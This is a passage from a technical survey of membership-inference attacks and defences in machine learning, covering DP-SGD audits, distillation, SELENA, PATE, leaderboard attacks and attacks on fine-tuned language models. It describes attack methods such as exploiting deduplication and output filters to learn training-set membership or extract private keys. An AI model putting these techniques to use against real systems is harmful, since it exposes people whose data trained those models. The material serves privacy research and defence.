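Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested how much a final model can leak when the attacker designs the target's gradients directly. The attacker chooses all of these gradients before training and makes each one as large as clipping allows, all in a single parameter. After training, the attacker checks how far that parameter has moved from its starting value. In a large network, ordinary records barely change any one parameter, so the shift caused by the target's gradients stands out.

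When the crafted gradient entered every one of 250 steps, the measured leakage matched the standard ε, so hiding the intermediate versions gave no extra privacy. That agrees with the calculation for a record used in all 100 steps. When the gradient entered only every fifth or 25th step, the measured leakage fell below the standard ε, and it fell further as the gap between insertions grew.

This lower leakage could mean that secrecy helped or that the attack was too weak. Cebere and colleagues therefore also let the attacker design the loss, with the crafted gradient inserted only at the first step. The later gradients pull the parameter one way if it is above a threshold and the other way if it is below, which preserves the initial difference. When batches were large relative to the noise, the final model leaked as much as the first step, so hiding the steps gave no extra privacy. When batches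 were small, the noise could overwhelm the pull, and leakage fell but levelled off above zero. If the later gradients didn't depend on the parameter, leakage would fall towards zero as steps accumulated.

The matches between measured leakage and the standard ε should be treated with some caution. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists this audit among several that appear to have tried many thresholds and reported the best result without correcting for the choice, which inflates the measured ε. Across the re-analysed audits, the correction lowered it by 5% to 93%. The result for a record used in every step has a separate mathematical basis, but the exact batch size at which hiding the intermediate versions starts to help is less certain.

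Ordinary training seems to leak much less than these constructions. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, proposed a rough estimate for an attacker who sees only the final model. It assumes that a record's gradient stays the same throughout training, in which case the privacy loss can be calculated exactly. They compared it with the standard ε and with the leakage they measured on an image network and on Gemma 2, a language model they fine-tuned on conversations:

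| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Rough estimate | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Reducing Gemma's batch size from 2,048 to 512 more than tripled the standard ε but hardly changed the measured leakage or the model's quality. This suggests that much of the standard ε comes from steps no outsider sees. The rough estimate isn't a guarantee, because Steinke and colleagues built artificial cases that exceed it, including one where the other training records make the model store its own history.

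A low leakage measurement may also reflect a weak test. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying samples during training. The measured ε fell to about zero in many tests, while the formal guarantee stayed the same. They conclude that either the true leakage is smaller than the theory predicts or current tests can't detect it.

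### Imitating the missing history

Without differential privacy, an attacker can learn more from the final model by imitating its training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) do this in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* by training a student model on the final model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

The attacker sends their own images to the target model and trains a student model to reproduce its probabilities, saving a copy of the student after each pass through the images. The attacker then computes the candidate sample's loss on every saved copy. An easy image that the target never trained on tends to have a low loss early, while the loss on a harder image that the target trained on falls more gradually. Both images may have the same low loss on the target itself, so the losses on the earlier copies help separate them.

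To learn these patterns, the attacker distils a shadow model in the same way and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier receives the losses on all the saved copies and the original model.

On CINIC-10, a larger collection of images like those in CIFAR-10, this attack identified 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best of five earlier attacks identified 0.6%, and LiRA with 256 shadow models identified 5.0%. Liu and colleagues' attack doesn't have to train new models for each candidate, so it takes much less computation than LiRA when there are many candidates. But it needs a lot of data, and it identified only 1.8% of members when it had 20,000 images for distillation instead of 220,000.

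The target's loss and the losses on the student copies both matter to the attack. It identified 1.7% of members using the student copies' losses without the target's. When it combined the target's loss with that of only the last copy, it identified 1.2%.

The target network overfitted heavily, with 97% accuracy on its training images and 61% on test images. Clipping the gradients without adding noise cut the attack's true-positive rate to 0.2%, but test accuracy fell to 52%. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the attack did no better than chance, but the model's accuracy was only 33%.

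Unlike the target's real earlier versions, the student's saved copies depend only on the final model's answers and the attacker's own data, so they can't contain information about the training set that those answers lack. The attack makes better use of one snapshot, but it doesn't recover when samples entered or left. Liu and colleagues didn't test how much better an attacker would do with the target's true history.

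### Each release is an intermediate version of the next

An operator can hide the steps between releases by not publishing checkpoints, as Modi and colleagues point out. But if the operator keeps training a released model, that release becomes an intermediate version of the next one, and the attacker has seen it. Any privacy gained from secrecy then applies only to the steps between two releases, and the privacy losses from all the releases add up.

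Hiding the intermediate versions helps much less when the operator releases snapshots often. In the example where each step brings models 1% closer, suppose the operator takes 120,000 steps in a year and uses the same record in all of them. A single release at the end causes as much privacy loss as 199 visible steps, and twelve evenly spaced releases cause as much as about 2,400. Releasing a snapshot every 100 steps causes as much as about 111,000, so hiding the steps in between has almost no effect.

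Withdrawing an old version, like discarding one after unlearning, doesn't erase saved answers or downloaded weights. To use saved answers, a membership attacker must have asked about the right sample before the version was withdrawn. An attacker needs less foresight for the attacks by Salem and colleagues, which use the same ordinary probes whatever the update contains. The attacker can send those probes to every version as it appears and decide later which update to study.

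Withdrawing an old version still helps against an attacker who becomes interested in a person only afterwards. The attacker might have distilled the old version while it was available, but the copy would be a poor substitute. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attack using only the loss on the last student copy identified 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no better than guessing.

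The operator can also release new versions less often. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gives outsiders 12 versions a year to compare instead of 52, and an attacker can date a change only to the nearest month. In the earlier example of weekly retraining on accumulated data with σ = 5, the total ε for a record from the first week was about 8.0. With the same noise in each of 12 monthly retrainings, it would be about 3.6.

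Larger updates also hide individual records better in the averaging example. If the operator combines four batches of ten records into one release, the attacker's true-positive rate for a record five standard deviations from the mean falls from 22% to about 6%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The benefit is less reliable for neural networks. Fu and colleagues' dating attack worked better with larger updates, and extra data didn't hide the phrases that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had repeated many times.

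Less frequent updates leave the model out of date for longer. New data takes about two weeks on average to reach the model with monthly updates, compared with three or four days with weekly ones. If the operator handles deletion requests on the same schedule, people also wait that much longer for the current model to stop using their data.

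## Keeping the data a model learns from apart from queries and tests

An operator can break the loop between probing and training by never training on users' queries. It can also answer queries about a sample using only models that didn't train on it, or set aside test data that no model trains on.

### Never training on queries

Ordinary users benefit most from this rule. When someone asks a service about an illness, as in the earlier example, their questions never enter an update set, so nobody can date the illness by comparing snapshots. The rule also stops an attacker's probes from changing the model.

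Keeping queries and tests out of the training data doesn't protect the training data itself, because an attacker can still compare the model's answers before and after an update. The rule may even make the attack more reliable. Without it, an operator may add the attacker's candidate sample to the training data just because the attacker asked about it, and the attacker could then wrongly conclude that someone else had contributed it.

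Attackers can still contribute data in other ways, such as uploads, product ratings or web pages that the operator later collects. Hillel and colleagues showed that they can also do so by voting on a chatbot's answers. An operator who excludes ordinary queries but trains on rated conversations therefore still lets any user who rates an answer add to the training data.

Queries can also leak even if the model is never trained on them. Some services compare each query with earlier ones to detect attacks, such as attempts to copy the model. They pool all users' queries so that an attacker can't avoid detection by opening many accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can use such a filter to learn about other people's queries. For example, if the filter rejects anything too similar to an earlier query, a rejection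 on the attacker's first attempt suggests that someone else has already sent a similar query.

### Testing for poison and hiding information from probes

The operator also needs a way to detect harmful training data, since some could still get in. For an intrusion detector, Barreno and colleagues proposed a test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points that resemble them. If the detector misses unusually many of these after retraining, someone may have tampered with its training data.

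Such a test can find only the kinds of damage it covers. An attacker who adds mislabelled copies of one person's photograph mainly changes the model's answer on that photograph, which is unlikely to be in the test set. Poisoned data that takes effect only after a later update would also pass the test.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested looking for a sudden cluster of queries near the decision boundary, which could mean that someone is mapping it. They compared this to detecting port scans, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. This method is suited to detecting attackers who want to evade a classifier, but a membership attacker may send one ordinary sample to each snapshot and produce no cluster.

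Barreno and colleagues were doubtful about secrecy as a defence. Attackers usually know something about the problem already, so the operator can't assume that all the training data is secret, and it is unclear how much hiding it achieves. An attacker who doesn't know what type of boundary the detector uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space. One who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, and they recommend assuming that attackers do know it. If many organisations run the same detector, an attacker can test intrusions on a public copy. Training a separate detector for each organisation avoids this, but leaves each detector with less data to learn from.

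They also suggested misleading the attacker, for instance by making a particular intrusion appear to be missing from the training data. Anyone who then tries that intrusion reveals themselves. HAMP, a more recent defence against membership inference, also misleads attackers, by replacing the model's confidence values with random ones and keeping only the order of the labels. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that the LiRA attack identified 2.1% of members against HAMP at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they instead ignored the confidences and recorded which of 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image the model labelled correctly, they identified nearly three times as many members.

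### Answering with models that never saw the sample

The operator can take the answer from a model that wasn't trained on the sample, instead of disguising the answer of one that was. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system called Split-AI.

In the paper's small example, the operator trains five models and leaves each sample out of two randomly chosen models. Models 4 and 5 train without sample A, models 2 and 3 without B, and models 1 and 2 without C. Each model therefore trains on about 60% of the data. When a user sends A, the system finds it in the training set and returns the average answer of models 4 and 5. When a user sends D, which isn't in the training set, the system picks a training sample at random, say B, and uses models 2 and 3, which trained without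 it.

In both cases, the answer comes from two randomly chosen models that never trained on the sample in the query. Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sends the exact sample once and sees only the answer can do no better than guess.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who changes the sample slightly. If the attacker alters one pixel of A, the system no longer recognises the image as A and may answer with models 1, 2 or 3, which trained on A. In tests on CIFAR-100, changing a single pixel by the smallest possible amount raised the attack's accuracy from 51% to 66%.

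Repeating a query can also reveal whether a sample is a member. The system always answers A with the same two models, but it picks a new pair each time someone sends D. Five models make ten possible pairs, so if all pairs are equally likely, a non-member would get five identical answers in a row only once in 10,000 times.

Tang and colleagues therefore don't release Split-AI. Their full defence, SELENA, sends each training sample to Split-AI once, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a new model on the same samples with those probabilities as labels. The operator can then delete the original models. Users query only the new model, which doesn't look anything up in the training data and always gives the same answer to the same query.

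With 25 models and each sample left out of ten, the results were:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, no defence | Test accuracy, SELENA | Best attack accuracy, no defence | Best attack accuracy, SELENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Purchase100 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 52.3% | 52.6% | 66.0% | 55.1% |

On Purchase100, DP-SGD at ε = 4 limited the attack's accuracy to 52.8% but cut test accuracy to 56.0%. SELENA's main drawback is the computation it requires. Training on CIFAR-100 with one processor took about 30 hours instead of two hours, though several processors can train the models in parallel.

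### Teachers that vote

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) separates the data more strictly and adds noise, which gives it a formal guarantee. As Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, describe it, the operator does the following:

1. Split the private data into parts that share no records, and train one model, a teacher, on each part.
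2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public sample, and let each one vote for a label.
3. Add random noise to the number of votes for every label, and keep only the label with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public samples, train a student on the public data with these labels, and release only the student.

Each record is in only one teacher's data, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 200 teachers choose between two labels, and the noise added to each count averages 20 votes in size. If the vote is 180 to 20, the noise changes the winner less than one time in a thousand, and one teacher's vote makes almost no difference. If the vote is 101 to 99, the noise makes the result nearly random, so one vote can shift the odds only slightly.

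If the noise on each count averages 1/γ votes, each label has a privacy loss of at most ε = 2γ, or 0.1 in this example. For T labels, Papernot and colleagues first give the total

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ · √(2T · log(1/δ)).

With 100 labels and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 5.8. Their more precise analysis, which uses the fact that near-unanimous votes reveal very little, lowered ε to 2.04 for a student that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a smaller δ, ε was 8.19 and the student was right 90.7% of the time.

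If users could query the teachers' noisy vote directly, every answer would add to the privacy loss. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) gives the same reason for labeling only some of the student's public data. Attackers can probe the trained student without limit, or even read its parameters, and the privacy guarantee doesn't weaken. If the operator puts all of a person's records in one teacher's part of the training data, the guarantee also covers everything that person contributed.

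Updates still add to the privacy loss. Suppose an operator retrains the teachers every week on the accumulated data and uses another 100 labels to train a new student. Over a year, the teachers answer 5,200 questions, and the simple formula gives ε of about 87 for a record present from the start. PATE also needs public data that resembles the private data. Papernot and colleagues expect that such data often exists, even in medicine, while Tang and colleagues say it often doesn't.

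### The samples that separation protects least

SELENA has no such guarantee, and the attack accuracies reported for it are averages, which can hide samples that are much easier to identify. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure LiRA's success separately for every image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a picture of people labelled "truck".

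To test SELENA and other defences, Aerni and colleagues inserted 500 canaries chosen to resemble the most exposed samples. Against SELENA, LiRA identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about twice the figure for ordinary images. The share of mislabelled canaries identified rose to 52.7% when each had a duplicate in the training data half the time, and the attack was almost perfect when near-duplicates were always present.

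The leak occurs because SELENA handles each sample separately. Suppose the training data contains a picture of a cat labelled "dog" and a near-identical picture labelled "cat". To produce new probabilities for the second picture, SELENA uses only models that didn't train on it. But some of those models trained on the first picture, so they predict "dog", and the final model learns this prediction.

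Tang and colleagues had recognised this weakness but argued that such pairs are rare. They compared CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images with differently labelled test images, and only six had a match within the smallest distance they tried. Aerni and colleagues found similar pairs in CIFAR-10's training data. An attacker who can contribute data could also create such a pair by submitting a near-duplicate of the target.

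Aerni and colleagues compared five defences of this kind with DP-SGD, which they ran with so little noise that its formal ε was in the thousands or higher. A LiRA attack on the most exposed samples identified at least 5.5 times as many members under the five defences as under DP-SGD at similar model accuracy. SELENA's model was 92–93% accurate, compared with 91% for the best DP-SGD model. Capping each sample's influence, as DP-SGD does, therefore seems to protect unusual samples better than choosing which models answer, even when ε is too large for the formal guarantee to be meaningful.

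### What a student learns about its teacher's data

Operators can also use distillation as a defence, by keeping a teacher model private and releasing only a student trained on the teacher's answers about data the teacher wasn't trained on. This resembles PATE, but without the vote among several teachers or the noise added to it.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used 30,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the teacher and 14,725 different ones to distill the student. They adapted LiRA, a membership inference attack, by training shadow teachers and distilling a shadow student from each. The attack was less accurate against students than against teachers on average, but distillation gave many samples almost no protection. For 5% of the teacher's images, the attack's accuracy was less than eight percentage points lower against the student.

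They then asked how a student could reveal images it had never seen. In one example, the attacker tried to tell whether a picture of a red parrot was in the teacher's training data by looking only at answers about ten other pictures, and was right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and a model trained on the parrot picture rated them as slightly more bird-like.

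An operator can't fully protect a training sample by refusing to answer questions about it, because answers about other samples can also reveal that the model trained on it. The risk varies widely between samples, though, and across all the images the indirect attack identified only about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

Duplicates between the teacher's and student's data made the leak worse, so Jagielski and colleagues recommend removing them. Mislabelled copies of the targeted samples in the teacher's data also exposed those samples through the student. The student's own training data got little protection, even from attackers who had to train a substitute for the teacher.

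Training on synthetic data doesn't solve the problem either. Aerni and colleagues tested a defence that trains the student only on images from a generative network. LiRA still identified 72.2% of mislabelled canaries in the teacher's data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When results were averaged over ordinary images instead, the defence looked like one of the most private.

### Answers that only the teacher sees

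On-policy distillation, a newer method of training language models, uses a similar separation. A student model writes its own answer to a question, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next word at each point in that answer. The student then adjusts its probabilities to match. In one version, the teacher also receives a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case, while the student receives only the question.

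In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model reveals which questions and reference answers were used to train it. The usual loss test hardly works because the student is never trained to reproduce the reference answers. On one mathematics model, the test's AUC was 0.516, where 0.5 is guessing.

Their attacker has the candidate question and reference answer, and asks the student to write eight new answers with both in view. The attacker then removes the reference answer and measures how probable each word is under the student and under eight reference models that trained on similar data without the candidate. The score for a word is

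log p(word under the student) − log p(word under the highest-scoring reference model).

If the student gives a word a probability of 60% and the highest probability from any reference model is 40%, the score is about 0.41. A score is positive when the student gives the word a higher probability than every reference model does. In the mathematics experiment, only 7% of words had positive scores, but about 83% of the words in the highest score range came from members. The attack counts positive scores in full, reduces the weight of negative ones, and averages the results.

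Across 15 models trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each model. When Lu and colleagues gave the existing attacks the same newly generated answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from using the student's answers instead of the reference answers.

Lu and colleagues also explain why comparing the student with the model it started from isn't enough. Training on other questions of the same kind makes many of the same words more likely, so a rise in probability alone doesn't show that a particular question was in the training data. The reference models correct for this shared effect. An attacker who compares two snapshots of a language model has the same problem and could use the same correction, but only if they can train such models.

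### Private data in an earlier stage of training

Some companies pretrain a model on a large private dataset, keep that model internal, and let outsiders query only versions fine-tuned on other data. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that these versions still reveal which samples were in the pretraining data.

The fine-tuned model may not have the target sample's label. If the pretrained model classified a hundred kinds of object and the fine-tuned one classifies breeds of pets, the attacker can't check the fine-tuned model's confidence that a picture shows a tractor. Abascal and colleagues instead use all the probabilities the model returns. They pretrain and fine-tune shadow models, half of them with the target in the pretraining data, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups by the probabilities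 they return.

The attack worked even when pretraining had barely helped with the new task, and even when the operator had fine-tuned with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used in fine-tuning, so the attack doesn't contradict it. If someone's record is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, and the operator fine-tunes with ε = 0.5, the total privacy loss for that record may be much larger than 0.5, because pretraining used the record without adding noise.

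### Filters that look at the training data

Operators often filter out duplicates before training, since models memorise repeated samples more easily. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this filtering. Suppose the filter deletes every copy of a repeated picture and ignores labels when it compares pictures. The attacker submits a copy of the target picture with a wrong label. If the target is already in the data, the filter deletes both pictures; otherwise, the model trains on the attacker's copy. The attacker therefore only has to find out whether the model learned the wrong label, which is much easier than detecting an ordinary sample.

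If the filter keeps one copy at random, the attacker's copy survives half the time and the result is less certain. But many filters also remove near-duplicates, and then the attacker can submit many slightly different versions. Such a filter might describe each picture by a list of numbers and remove pairs whose similarity is at least 0.9. Debenedetti and colleagues construct versions that have a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only 0.9², or 0.81, to each other. The filter keeps all of them if the target is absent, but can remove them as duplicates of the target if it is present.

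This also breaks the differential privacy guarantee if the operator calculates ε only for the training that follows. Suppose the attacker submits 100 versions and the filter deletes all near-duplicates. Adding the target then removes 100 other records from training, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for one record becomes at best ε = 100 for the target. To account for this, the operator has to calculate ε for the filtering and training together.

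Filters on a model's output can reveal even more. Some services stop a language model from repeating its training text word for word. An attacker can get the model to produce a candidate passage and see whether the filter blocks it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this gives almost perfect membership inference. They used it to find the exact cutoff date of the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They also recovered private keys from another language model's training data, and the attack works even if the model hasn't memorised the keys. If an operator updates such a filter with every snapshot, the first snapshot at which it blocks a passage would reveal when that passage entered the training data.

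### How repeated scoring reveals a test set

Operators also keep test data out of training to measure how well each snapshot works on new samples. This can show that a model overfits, but it doesn't protect the training data. The measurement becomes unreliable if someone can keep submitting models and adjusting them to the scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose there are five test samples with yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits four random guesses:

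| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Guess A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Guess B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Guess C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Guess D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The contestant discards D because it got fewer than half right, and takes a majority vote among the others for each sample. The vote gets four right, although the contestant never looked at the samples.

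With 4,000 hidden labels, a random guess at all of them that scores above average gets only about 50.6% right. But 1,000 random submissions produce about 500 such guesses, and a majority vote among those should get about 61% right. The contestant's advantage over guessing grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels.

Blum and Hardt tested this attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The vote scored well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack. With 4,000 labels, rounding begins to hinder the attack only at steps of about 0.016.

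### Giving fewer and less exact answers

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a contestant can see only about 100 different scores, however many predictions they submit. The possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method, so honest contestants would have lost little.

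The Ladder's protection depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant with unlimited accounts can use a new one for each submission and never have a previous best to beat. It also calculates that the Ladder's guarantee requires about a million test samples to keep the error to 0.01, though the method may do better in practice.

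*Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority vote that works well against the standard Ladder. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of labels, mostly stops this attack. With 4,000 labels, the standard deviation is almost five percentage points, which could easily hide the difference between two good contestants.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, allows more general questions. It computes each answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If a classifier is right on 84% of the training data and 83% of the held-out data, the analyst sees only the 84%, which reveals very little about the held-out samples. If the figures are 95% and 80%, the analyst sees the 80% with noise added. The noise protects the held-out data with differential privacy. After a certain number of these noisy answers,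 the operator needs fresh data.

Blum and Hardt note that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions if each question can depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best score instead of answering every question.

The same concern applies to a test set for detecting poison. If the operator releases only snapshots that pass the test, an attacker who contributes data may learn from each release or delay whether the last contribution passed. Weekly updates would give the attacker at most 52 yes-or-no answers a year, far too few to reconstruct a test set of thousands of samples. Publishing exact test scores for every snapshot would reveal much more.

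| Separation | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping queries out of training | Probes that change the model; users' questions becoming training data | Comparing snapshots; contributing through votes, uploads or web pages; leaks from stored queries |
| A special test set for poisoning | Poison that makes the model fail on known cases | Damage to samples outside the test set; poison with a delayed effect |
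| Split-AI | A single query with the exact sample | Slightly altered queries; repeated queries |
| SELENA | Most of the leakage on ordinary samples | Unusual samples, especially those with near-duplicates |
| PATE | Learning more about one record than ε allows | Facts about the whole population; privacy loss that grows with each new student |
| A student trained on other data | Part of the average leakage from the teacher's data | The teacher's most exposed samples; the student's own data |
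| Releasing only fine-tuned versions | Direct queries to the pretrained model | Membership in the pretraining data |
| Removing duplicates, or blocking copied text | Some memorisation; word-for-word copying | Membership inference from what the filter removes or blocks |
| A held-out test set | Good scores from memorising training data | Hidden labels, through repeated scoring; everything about the training data |
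| The Ladder or the reusable holdout | Most of the gain from repeated scoring | Attackers with many accounts (the Ladder); a limited number of corrections (the reusable holdout) |

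## Whether the attacks carry over to deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far ran against models that researchers had trained themselves. To compare versions of a deployed system, an attacker needs answers from snapshots taken shortly before and after the update. The answers should include probabilities, because plain text reveals much less. The update has to be small, or repeat the same samples many times. The attacker also needs a candidate sample, unless they only want a rough idea of what the update contained. To set a threshold, they need comparable samples that the operator certainly didn't train on.

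Few real systems meet all these conditions. The main exception is a language model fine-tuned from a public one, if outsiders can get its weights or probabilities.

### Language models and their pretraining data

Companies often pretrain a large language model in a single pass over an enormous collection of text, so each text affects the model only slightly. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well an attacker could do with a very large computing budget. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target.

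When the models were trained for one pass over the usual amount of text for their size, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing. The largest model had one of the lowest AUCs, at 0.553, but AUC didn't fall steadily with size. Repeating the training text mattered more than size. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

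Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest in one test, 713 were members. Half of the candidates were members, so this is better than guessing but far from proof. If one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been members. Hayes and colleagues also tried to make the model reproduce the members that LiRA had flagged. Even for the text that was easiest to reproduce, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

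Attacks without shadow models do worse. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six of them on Pythia language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and every AUC was between 0.487 and 0.513.

### What an earlier checkpoint adds

None of those attacks used an earlier version of the model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much having one helps an attacker, using OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI has published this model's training data, their order and many of the model's checkpoints. The institute pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated this second stage with some documents swapped in.

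They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs of similar type, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair went into the training data. The institute's original model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the swapped documents, so it shows what the new model would have been like without them.

For documents that were new to the model and went in once, the final model's loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Comparing that loss with another model's helped, but how much depended on the other model:

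| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint from before the 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original model, with the data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs for a test of whether the operator trained on a whole collection. With that many pairs, the test detects real use 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

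An ordinary outsider has the access described in the first row. The 50-billion-token stage is one enormous update, and having snapshots from before and after it helps only a little. In the second row, the attacker must be able to repeat the operator's training on almost the same data, which is realistic only when the operator has published the recipe. Even the comparison in the third row, which no real attacker could make, identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

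With a separate threshold for each type of document, the best comparison model identified 52% of short StackExchange posts but 5.5% of scientific papers. The share of papers identified also rose with the number of copies, from 6% for one to 41% for four and 79% for eight, although each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Banaei and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during the 50-billion-token stage. A document's effect on the model peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. For documents from roughly the first sixth of the stage, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. An attacker therefore needs a snapshot taken soon after the model trains on a sample.

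The effect of later documents faded less but was also smaller to begin with, because the training steps shrank towards zero. These two tendencies nearly cancelled, so the final model exposed early and late documents about equally. Someone with access to only that model might wrongly conclude that these effects don't fade.

After the institute's full procedure for turning the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC with the best comparison model fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

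### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is much riskier, because operators usually make several passes over a small dataset. The attacker may also have the earlier snapshot, since many companies start from a model that anyone can download.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces an attack for this case that needs no shadow models. The attacker runs the candidate text through the base model and the fine-tuned one, and keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each one, the attacker measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at five such positions are +0.6, +0.4, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 1.2/0.3 = 4.

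The wrong guesses are informative for the same reason that mislabelled copies make a sample easier to detect. Training corrects the model most strongly where it gives the correct answer a low probability, and only texts in the training data receive this correction directly.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 short passages of news. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones. The table gives the share of members identified:

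| Model | Full, 1% false positives | LoRA, 1% false positives | Full, 0.1% false positives | LoRA, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

At the stricter threshold, full fine-tuning of Llama 2 exposes people even to an attacker with a long list of candidates. If one in a hundred candidates is a member of the training set, about 91% of those the attack flags are members, compared with about 30% when the model is fine-tuned with LoRA.

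LoRA isn't a dependable defence, though. On a different news dataset, the attack identified 46.7% of the members in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Stopping after one pass isn't enough either. In a smaller test with 1,000 members, full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL exposed 54% of them after the first pass and 90% after the third.

These before-and-after attacks target real language models and work far better than any attack on pretraining data. An operator who keeps fine-tuning a model on small batches of customer records and lets outsiders see the model's probabilities should expect similar exposure.

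A lower loss on a text after fine-tuning is still weak evidence by itself that the text was in the training data. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on those texts and by 0.331 on similar texts that weren't in the training data. So about 84% of the fall came from the model getting better at that kind of text, rather than from membership.

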